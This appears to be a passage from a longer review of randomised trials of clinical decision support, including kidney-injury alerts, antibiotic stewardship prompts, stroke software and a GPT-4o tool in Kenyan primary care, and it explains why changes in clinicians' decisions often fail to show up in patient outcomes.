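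Three large randomised trials of alerts for acute kidney injury differ mainly in how much the alert added to the diagnosis. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up with a link to a list of low-risk tests in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven system in the United States. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a text message with general advice at a hospital in Nanjing, China. The Yale group's later trial, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, tested a pop-up that prompted clinicians to stop particular drugs. All three trials randomised patients rather than clinicians.

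| Trial | Patients | Change in care (alert v usual care) | Patient outcome (alert v usual care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 6,030 | Intravenous fluid drip ordered: 38.4% v 34.8% | Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days: 21.3% v 20.9%; relative risk 1.02 (0.93–1.13) |
| Li and colleagues | 2,208 | New intravenous fluids: 82.6% v 61.8%. Anti-inflammatory painkillers within 3 days: 5.0% v 11.0% | Death within 7 days: 11.9% v 10.3%; difference 1.6 points (−1.0 to 4.2) |
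| Medication-targeted alerts | 5,060 | A targeted drug stopped within 24 hours: 61.1% v 55.9% | Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days: 23.1% v 25.3%; relative risk 0.92 (0.83–1.01) |

Little change in clinicians' behaviour is a plausible reason the 2021 Yale trial found no benefit. Clinicians ordered slightly more fluids and urine tests and recorded the diagnosis more often (70% v 63%), but they asked kidney specialists for help no more often. Low power does not explain the result, because the trial had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting a 20% relative reduction, and the confidence interval excludes any reduction of more than 7%.

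The Nanjing trial suggests that explanation is incomplete. Its alert advised clinicians to optimise the patient's circulation, stop unnecessary drugs that harm the kidneys and adjust antibiotic doses, and gave the kidney specialists' phone number. Besides the changes in the table, clinicians who received the alert tested the urine of 36.2% of patients, against 13.0% without it, and corrected anaemia in 46.0%, against 23.2%. Yet the primary outcome, the fall in kidney function over the next week, was about the same in both groups. In-hospital dialysis was slightly more common with the alert (18.8% against 15.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers dropped more than half of the 4,536 patients after randomisation because the software could not screen out everyone who did not qualify, but the remaining groups were similar.

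A large change in care with no gain for patients suggests that the care was of little use, at least when clinicians gave it so widely. Wilson and colleagues point out that acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven treatment to limit it. Fluids can help dehydrated patients but harm those with heart failure, who made up 44% of the patients in their trial. If an alert leads clinicians to give fluids to both groups, the average effect may be zero.

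Clinicians' beliefs could also affect the result. A clinician who assumes that most kidney injury comes from dehydration will take the alert as a reason to give fluids, and one who suspects a drug will check the prescriptions. The average result would depend on how many clinicians hold each belief and how often they are right about their patients. Neither research team asked clinicians what they thought had caused the injury or what they expected fluids to do. The Nanjing data are evidence against the explanation that clinicians changed their behaviour too little, but without this information they cannot show whether fluids do not help or were given to the wrong patients.

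### More deaths in the two non-teaching hospitals

In the two non-teaching hospitals in the 2021 Yale trial, 59 patients with an alert (15.6%) died within 14 days, compared with 33 without one (8.6%), a relative risk of 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72). The relative risk at the four teaching hospitals was 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06). The two non-teaching hospitals had only 765 patients between them.

Chance could plausibly explain the excess deaths in the non-teaching hospitals. Wilson and colleagues added a check for differences between hospitals to the protocol before alerts began in the non-teaching hospitals, but they chose to compare teaching with non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results. Since 8.9% of patients died in both arms of the whole trial, more deaths with alerts in some hospitals had to be accompanied by fewer in others. The researchers think chance is unlikely, given a P value of 0.003.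 They also report that adjusting for patients' characteristics reduced the relative risk only to 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31), and that the death rate in the non-teaching hospitals two years earlier was 8.6%, the same as in the group without alerts. They still call the finding hypothesis-generating and say it would be premature to attribute it to the hospitals' non-teaching status.

If the harm was real, its cause is unknown. The researchers looked for something the alert changed that in turn raised the risk of death, but fluids, signs of fluid overload, drugs, specialist consultations and whether the alert went to a senior doctor did not account for the deaths. A simple calculation also suggests that extra fluids can't explain the whole increase. Across all six hospitals, alerts raised the share of patients with a new order for a fluid drip or a rapid infusion by less than five percentage points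 in total. If the rise was similar in the non-teaching hospitals, deaths there would have gone up by less than five points, not the observed seven, even if every extra infusion had killed the patient.

Alert fatigue, the tendency to disregard alerts when there are too many, does not appear to explain the deaths either, because adjusting for the number of other alerts clinicians received made no difference. The researchers also suggest that alerts may distract staff from more important care, or make doctors feel they have to act in case of a lawsuit, but they could not test either idea with their data.

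Clinicians' beliefs could explain a difference between hospitals. Doctors in a small hospital without trainees may have different views about fluids, drugs or when to stop intervening, and an alert would prompt them to act on those views. But a difference between hospitals is very weak evidence for this explanation, because almost anything else that differs between them could explain it equally well. To test the explanation, researchers would have had to ask clinicians at every hospital what they believed and check whether harm varied with those beliefs, both within and between hospitals.

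### Naming the drug

The Yale group prompted clinicians to stop specific drugs, and the results depended on the drug. Clinicians still had to decide whether to follow the prompt, but they no longer had to think of stopping the drug themselves.

- For anti-inflammatory painkillers, which guidelines already tell doctors to stop, clinicians stopped them in 82% of patients with the alert and 79% without. The alert had little to add.
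- For a group of blood pressure drugs, clinicians stopped them more often (71% v 62%), but patients did no better. Experts disagree about whether stopping these drugs helps, since they may also protect the kidney.
- For proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, clinicians stopped them in 22% of patients instead of 17%. The combined outcome of worse kidney injury, dialysis or death fell from 31% to 27%, a relative risk of 0.88 (0.79 to 0.98).

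In the proton pump inhibitor trial, patients had fewer bad outcomes with the alert, but stopping the drug cannot explain most of that benefit. For every hundred patients, the alert led to five more stopping the drug and four fewer having a bad outcome. If stopping the drug were the whole reason, it would have had to prevent a bad outcome in four of those five patients, even though fewer than one patient in three has such an outcome. In the trial's own analysis, stopping the drug accounted for 10.7% of the benefit, with a wide interval of 2.9% to 44.7%. The rest may come from other care that the alert prompted, or from chance.

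This trial took place in four hospitals, and each had almost the same share of the patients as one of the four teaching hospitals in the 2021 trial, so they may be the same hospitals. If so, this trial left out the two hospitals where deaths rose, and it cannot show whether a more specific alert would be safer in hospitals like them.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with lower mortality, but they were associated with less worsening of the kidney injury, more consultations with kidney specialists and more dialysis. More dialysis could mean that clinicians recognised serious cases earlier or that they treated some patients who did not need it, and we can't tell which from a pooled average.

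### Mortality predictions for patients with cancer

Some cancer centres use predicted mortality to prompt serious-illness conversations, in which a clinician asks a patient about their values, goals and wishes for care. Guidelines recommend having these conversations early, yet most patients with cancer die without one on record. Clinicians need to know less to use a forecast this way than to choose a chemotherapy dose. A patient who will probably die within six months is a candidate for the conversation whether or not more treatment would help, so a wrong belief about past treatment does less harm.

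In the survey experiment by Parikh and colleagues described earlier, survival estimates made oncologists' own predictions more accurate but hardly changed their recommendations for advance care planning. Researchers have therefore combined forecasts with nudges, which are prompts that make the desired action easier to take or harder to overlook. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reports a stepped-wedge trial of this approach, in which groups of clinicians started using the intervention at different dates.

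*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (2024) tested nudges to clinicians, patients, both or neither in a cluster-randomised trial of 4,450 patients with a high predicted risk of death within 180 days. Nudging both marginally increased documented conversations compared with an active control (ratio of hazard ratios 1.55).

Neither design isolates the effect of the forecast. When clinicians receive a mortality estimate and a prompt together, they may have more conversations because the estimate changed their view of the patient's prognosis, or only because the prompt reminded them of something they already meant to do. Researchers could separate the two by giving some clinicians the prompt without the estimate for the same patients. They would also need to track treatment, because an oncologist who has seen a poor forecast may use it to decide about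 chemotherapy, which a count of conversations would not capture.

### Early warning in intensive care

Early-warning systems predict that a patient is about to deteriorate, for example from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) covers ten randomised trials, with about 100,000 patients, found in a search up to November 2025. Five tested AI and five other computerised decision support.

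Eight of the ten trials improved at least one measure of the care process, such as how early staff recognised deterioration or how closely they followed a protocol. A trial that records many such measures can easily improve one of them, so these eight results are weaker evidence than they seem. Two trials reported lower mortality, one with a sepsis prediction model and one with a machine-learning early-warning system. Most of the others found no consistent effect on patients.

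The lack of an effect on mortality is also weaker evidence against early warning than it seems, because changes in deaths are much harder to detect than changes in treatment, as in the earlier sample-size example. If 20% of patients in intensive care die, and warnings lead clinicians to treat one patient in ten differently and so lower those patients' risk by five percentage points, mortality falls only to 19.5%. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 100,000 in each group to detect this reliably, or twice as many as all ten trials enrolled together. A null result for mortality in most trials of early warning therefore cannot rule out a worthwhile benefit. The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the two positive trials. For a trial of ordinary size to detect a fall in mortality, the warnings would have to change the care of many more patients than in this example,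 or the treatment would have to work far better.

Clinicians' beliefs about why a predicted risk is low could also matter. A doctor might see a low predicted risk and delay treatment, even though the risk is low only because staff usually treat such patients promptly, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma. It is hard to tell whether this happened in any of the ten trials. Munoz and colleagues found that the reports often gave incomplete information about where the training data came from, which version of the algorithm was running and how clinicians interacted with it.

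## Trials that gave clinicians a recommendation or the expected result of each treatment

A clinician who gets only a survival forecast has to work out how much each treatment would help. Software can help by recommending a treatment or forecasting the result of each option. In Utrecht, fewer surgical patients had nausea after anaesthetists began seeing a recommended treatment beside the predicted risk, but the study compared patients before and after the change, so something else may have caused the drop.

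Randomised trials have tested recommendations in antibiotic treatment, stroke and primary care. None of them included a group of clinicians who saw only a risk estimate, so the evidence on whether recommendations change decisions more than risk estimates do comes from comparing trials of different diseases in different hospitals.

### How much decisions changed

The INSPIRE trials, four cluster-randomised trials in hospitals of the US chain HCA Healthcare, produced the largest change in prescribing. Doctors often start patients on extended-spectrum antibiotics, which also kill resistant bacteria, because laboratory results take days and they fear missing a resistant infection. In the pneumonia trial (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024, *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*), software checked every order for such a drug in the first three days. If it estimated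 the patient's risk of a resistant infection at below 10%, it recommended a standard antibiotic, and the doctor could accept the recommendation with one click or override it.

In the 29 hospitals with the prompts, the share of patients who received any extended-spectrum antibiotic in those three days fell from 50.0% to 38.1%. In the 30 hospitals without them, it fell from 51.5% to 50.1%. Days of treatment with these drugs fell by 28.4% relative to the comparison hospitals (95% confidence interval 22.2% to 34.1%). *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (Gohil, Septimus, Kleinman and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall of 17.4% for urinary infections. The falls in the two later trials were 28% for skin infections and 35% for abdominal infections.

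Clinicians had to do little causal reasoning themselves, because whether a patient carries a resistant organism is a fact about the patient today, unlike a survival time that depends on past doses. An expert panel had also chosen the 10% threshold, so clinicians did not have to decide how much risk was acceptable.

Yet few doctors changed an order because of a prompt. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Computerized stewardship alert tied to improved antibiotic prescribing for skin, abdominal infections* that 9.5% of prescribers in the skin trial and 12.2% in the abdominal trial switched to a standard drug in response. Much of the fall in the pneumonia trial came from doctors choosing extended-spectrum drugs for fewer patients to begin with (26.1% against 35.5%), and the prompt appeared only after such a choice. In an editorial on the two later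 trials, Shinya Hasegawa and Daniel Livorsi suggest that doctors may have changed their habits after one or two prompts, or after learning how the software estimates the risk.

The prompts in the pneumonia trial may have changed what doctors believed about resistant infections. The software classified more than 96% of patients as low-risk, and fewer than 2% of those turned out to have a resistant organism. A doctor who had thought such infections were common could learn otherwise from a few prompts and then prescribe differently for everyone. But the hospitals with prompts also received teaching about local resistance rates and reports on each clinician's prescribing, and either could have had the same effect. Because the researchers randomised whole hospitals, they measured the combined effect of the prompts, teaching and reports. If they had randomised patients, doctors would have applied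 what they learned to the control group too, and the measured effect would have been much smaller.

The other two large trials changed decisions less. Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, randomised 77 Chinese hospitals and enrolled 21,603 patients with a recent ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery. In 38 hospitals, doctors had software that analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment. Patients in these hospitals received 91.4% of the guideline-recommended steps they were eligible for, compared with 89.8% in the hospitals without the software. Doctors were already doing most of what the guidelines recommend, so the software could not add much.

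*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-4o in Kenya. The model responded to whatever the clinician typed into the patient's record with advice on diagnosis and treatment and a green, yellow or red signal. The clinicians were 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors in Kenyan primary care. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients, because an officer who had the model for some patients could have used what they learned from it with the others.

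Six family physicians rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes in 2,000 of the consultation records. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the model for each of the three. The researchers also checked what officers did for particular conditions, and the model made no clear difference to that.

| Decision | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
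| Patients with fever who got an antibiotic | 79% | 76% |
| Patients with fever whose antibiotic treatment was right, including none | 46% | 42% |
| Adults with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Those newly diagnosed who started treatment | 23.5% | 17.4% |
| Assessed children under five diagnosed with malnutrition | 36% | 38% |
| Those children referred to a nutritionist | 29% | 34% |

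All of these differences could be due to chance, and some of the groups were small (315 patients with fever, for instance). But the table is a reason to doubt the title of the University of Birmingham's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The physicians rated what officers had written, and officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be the model's own text. The one sign of a real change in prescribing was that spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient. The model cost 4 cents per patient.

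### Forecasting the result of an operation

Showing the expected result of each option leaves the choice with the clinician and the patient. The completed trial that comes closest to this tested a tool that forecasts the results of only one option. In *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025) tested Joint Insights, which predicts how likely a patient with advanced knee arthritis is to improve meaningfully after a knee replacement, and how likely complications are. It does not predict how the patient would do with physiotherapy, weight loss or no treatment. Its developers trained the model on more than 700,000 people who had the operation, so, like the ECMO models trained only on patients on ECMO, it did not learn from patients who went without the treatment.

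The trial took place at one clinic in Austin, Texas. One group of 101 patients received educational material, questions about their preferences and the forecast, while the other 100 patients received only the educational material. The forecast group scored higher on a questionnaire about the quality of the decision (84.4 against 71.4 out of 100), and more of them received a treatment that matched their stated choice (91% against 76%). More of them also had the operation (24.8% against 15.0%), but chance could explain that difference.

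After six to nine months, patients in the forecast group also rated their knees much better than the other group did, at 69.5 against 47.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Changes in who had surgery cannot easily explain this 22.5-point gap. If surgery had raised the 24.8% of the forecast group who had it from that group's average starting score of 37.9 to 100, and had done nothing for anyone in the other group, the gap would be about 15 points (24.8% × 62). Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the tool made patients more engaged and better at keeping to their treatment plans. Results in the forecast group were similar with and without surgery.

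The results may have less favourable explanations. Patients knew which group they were in and scored their own knees. The surgeons also knew the groups, and one of the two who led the clinic had helped develop the tool. He and the lead researcher, also a co-developer, declare no personal financial interest in it, but their university has a royalty agreement with OM1, the company that markets it. In the press release *New Lancet-Published Study Shows AI-Powered Decision Support Tool Improves Decision Quality*, OM1 presents the trial as validating its tool. The paper acknowledges that nobody has published a peer-reviewed account of how the company built and tested the model.

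The trial also cannot separate the effect of the forecast from that of the questions about preferences, which might improve a decision by themselves. In an earlier trial of the same tool with 129 patients, *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021), patients who used the tool also had better decisions and better knee scores. The knee benefit appeared at three months, when the larger trial had no clear difference (51.4 against 48.3). Another team tested individual forecasts for knee replacement in two trials. As Jayakumar and colleagues describe them, the forecasts improved the quality of decisions in the first trial but had no clear advantage over usual care in regret, satisfaction or quality of life in the second.

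Choosing an antidepressant would suit this approach better, because a doctor has many drugs to compare and little to go on. Perlman, Mehltretter and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a differential treatment selection model for depression*, built a model for this purpose using data from clinical trials that assigned drugs at random. Popescu, Golden and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Clinical Feasibility of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered, Web-Based Clinical Decision Support*, studied whether a decision support tool for depression was practical to use. Researchers from the Montreal company Aifred Health worked on both studies. Neither kind of study can show that patients recover more often when their doctor sees the forecasts, because that requires a randomised comparison of care with and without them.

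### Whether patients did better

The benefit was clearest in the stroke trial. Within three months, 2.9% of patients in the hospitals with the software had another stroke, had a heart attack or died of vascular disease, compared with 3.9% in the other hospitals (hazard ratio 0.74, 0.58 to 0.93). After a year the figures were 4.0% and 5.5%, and serious bleeding was no more common with the software.

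The measured improvement in care is too small to explain the drop in events. Each patient was eligible for about 7.6 of the recommended steps, so a gain of 1.6 percentage points means about 12 extra steps per 100 patients. There was about one fewer event per 100 patients. If the extra steps were the only reason, each would have had to lower a patient's risk by more than eight percentage points, but the average risk was only 3.9%.

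The software may have improved care that the score does not count. The NeuroNews article *AI-based decision support system helps improve post-stroke vascular outcomes at three months* reports that the score combines eight measures from the start of the hospital stay and five from discharge. A patient who received any suitable drug could count as a success, even if a different one would have fitted the cause of the stroke better. Other possible reasons do not involve the recommendations. The neurologists had training before the trial, and everyone knew which hospitals had the software. Zixiao Li, who presented the results, pointed out that outpatient care may have differed between hospitals.

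Disability and deaths from all causes did not differ significantly. NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) reported fewer deaths based on a conference talk, but the later *BMJ* paper did not confirm this. The lack of a significant effect on disability is unsurprising because most disability comes from the first stroke, and even if every prevented event would have left a patient disabled, the rate of disability would have fallen by only one percentage point.

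In the Kenyan trial, the main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, a missed diagnosis and death. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) leans towards a benefit. The direction could reverse because the groups were spread unevenly over the 16 clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the model and 401 without it, and another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If treatment was more likely to fail at the first clinic whoever saw the patient, the raw figures would make the model look worse than it was, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer.

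After adjustment, they estimate that the model prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 prevented to one caused. They designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Reliably detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 16,000 patients per group, using the researchers' own allowance for patients who share an officer, and this trial had fewer than 5,000. It therefore rules out a large benefit but provides little evidence about a modest one. Newer models have since overtaken the one it tested.

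In the antibiotic trials, the main concern for patients was that narrower drugs might harm them. Length of stay was about the same with and without the prompts in all four trials. In the pneumonia trial, 6.7% of patients with the prompts and 6.9% without them were transferred to intensive care. The evidence against harm is weaker in the two later trials, where the hazard ratios for transfer to intensive care were 1.14 (1.00 to 1.31) for skin infections and 1.10 (0.99 to 1.23) for abdominal infections. A value above 1 means more or earlier transfers with the prompts. The researchers judged the first result acceptable by their planned test and the second indeterminate. The expected benefits, such as fewer side effects and fewer resistant bacteria, are mostly too rare or too slow to appear in a comparison of hospital stays.

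### Why better decisions may leave outcomes unchanged

Suppose a recommendation changes the treatment of 10% of patients and each change is a good one, lowering that patient's risk of death by two percentage points. The other 90% get the treatment they would have had anyway. The overall death rate therefore falls by

10% × 2 points = 0.2 points,

for example from 10% to 9.8%. For a trial that randomises individual patients, with 80% power and a 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is approximately

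n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the recommendation. With 0.10 and 0.098 this gives about 350,000 patients per group.

| Share of decisions that change | Fall in risk per changed decision | Overall death rate | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 points | 10% to 8% | 3,200 |
| 50% | 2 points | 10% to 9% | 13,500 |
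| 10% | 5 points | 10% to 9.5% | 55,000 |
| 10% | 2 points | 10% to 9.8% | 350,000 |

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the share of decisions that change. If one decision in ten changes, the average effect is a tenth as large and the trial has to be about a hundred times as big as one in which every decision changes. Randomising clinicians instead of patients increases the required sample further. The Kenyan researchers' allowance for clustering multiplies it by 1.5, which raises the sample size in the last row to 525,000.

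Trials of rare events need even more patients because there is less to prevent. Lowering a 10% risk by two points is a relative reduction of a fifth. The same relative reduction in a 2% risk is only 0.4 points among patients whose treatment decision changes and 0.04 points across all patients, so a trial would need about 1.9 million patients per group. In Kenya, 17 patients in the group without the model and 14 in the group with it died or went to hospital, and the researchers calculated that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

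Short follow-up hides benefits that build up slowly. Suppose someone with high blood pressure has a 10% risk of a stroke or heart attack over ten years, and a drug lowers that risk by a quarter, or 2.5 percentage points. If the benefit is spread evenly over the ten years, then in the first 14 days the drug prevents about one event per 10,000 treated patients. In the Kenyan trial, 23 patients seen by officers with the model started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure, so even perfect decisions about all of them could not have changed the trial's result.

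Many of the patients would also have recovered whatever the officer did. Alastair Denniston, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's announcement that much of primary care deals with illnesses that get better by themselves.

Researchers can reduce the dilution by running the software silently in the control group and comparing only the patients for whom it would have objected to the clinician's plan. In the example above, suppose the software objects in 20% of cases and clinicians change course in half of those. The death rate among flagged patients then falls from 10% to 9%. Detecting that difference takes 13,500 flagged patients per group, or about 67,500 total patients per group instead of 350,000. The INSPIRE researchers had the data for such a comparison, since the software recorded each patient's estimated risk in both groups of hospitals but displayed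 the prompts in only one. The software must flag patients based on the clinician's first plan, made before any advice. As the antibiotic trials illustrate, clinicians who are used to the software may write better first plans, and the flagged patients in the two groups would then no longer be alike.

Alternatively, a trial can measure only decisions if earlier trials have already established what the treatment does. For example, a hospital could reasonably adopt a tool that gets more patients onto a proven stroke drug without repeating the trial of the drug. Measuring only decisions would not work for the Kenyan notes, because nobody knows how much a better written treatment plan helps a patient.

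### What a recommendation can cost

A recommendation can itself be wrong, while a clinician given only a forecast can misinterpret it. When psychiatrists chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, wrong recommendations lowered their scores and right ones helped little. In practice, the harm depends on how often the advice is wrong and how clinicians respond to it. The Kenyan trial provides figures on both from 1,000 cases in which the model raised a red alert and physicians later reviewed its advice.

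| Physicians' rating of the advice | Cases |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

Sound advice was about 22 times as common as unsafe advice (918 cases against 42). If officers were equally likely to act on both, the alerts would do more harm than good overall only if unsafe advice did, on average, over 22 times as much harm as sound advice did good. That is possible, because sound advice often makes little difference to a minor illness, whereas unsafe advice could lead an officer to miss a serious one. The researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the model, but they note that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

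The more common problem was that officers did not act on good advice. They followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Only 82 pieces of advice were neutral or unsafe, so the reviewers considered the advice sound in at least 634 of those 716 cases.

Some of those officers may have been right to reject the advice. The model used only what the officer had typed in, and an officer sitting with the patient can notice things that never reach the record, like the surgeon who reminded colleagues that a patient's tumour was bleeding. Following every red alert would have avoided the officers' mistakes but also ignored what they had noticed. Researchers could distinguish good reasons from mistakes by asking officers for their reason each time they reject the advice, and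 then comparing how the patients fared.

A recommendation also leaves out how close the choice was. If each unit of the drug adds 0.46 months in the 2-Step Agent's hypothetical hospital, an 80 kg patient can expect 8.6 months on 10 units and 13.2 months on 20. Software that requires a gain of at least five months recommends 10 units, and it would give the same advice if the gain were one week. A patient who would accept the side effects for 4.6 more months gets the wrong treatment, and neither the patient nor the clinician can tell that the decision was worth discussing. If the screen displays both estimates, they can apply their own threshold.

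Showing clinicians the expected result of each treatment does not protect against errors in the forecasts. In the myeloma experiment, most physicians changed their choice after seeing the forecasts, before they knew whether the model performed well. This format does leave clinicians with a decision to make, which may matter for their skills over time. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode those skills. Their trial enrolled patients for only 12 weeks and did not test how officers performed after losing access to the model.
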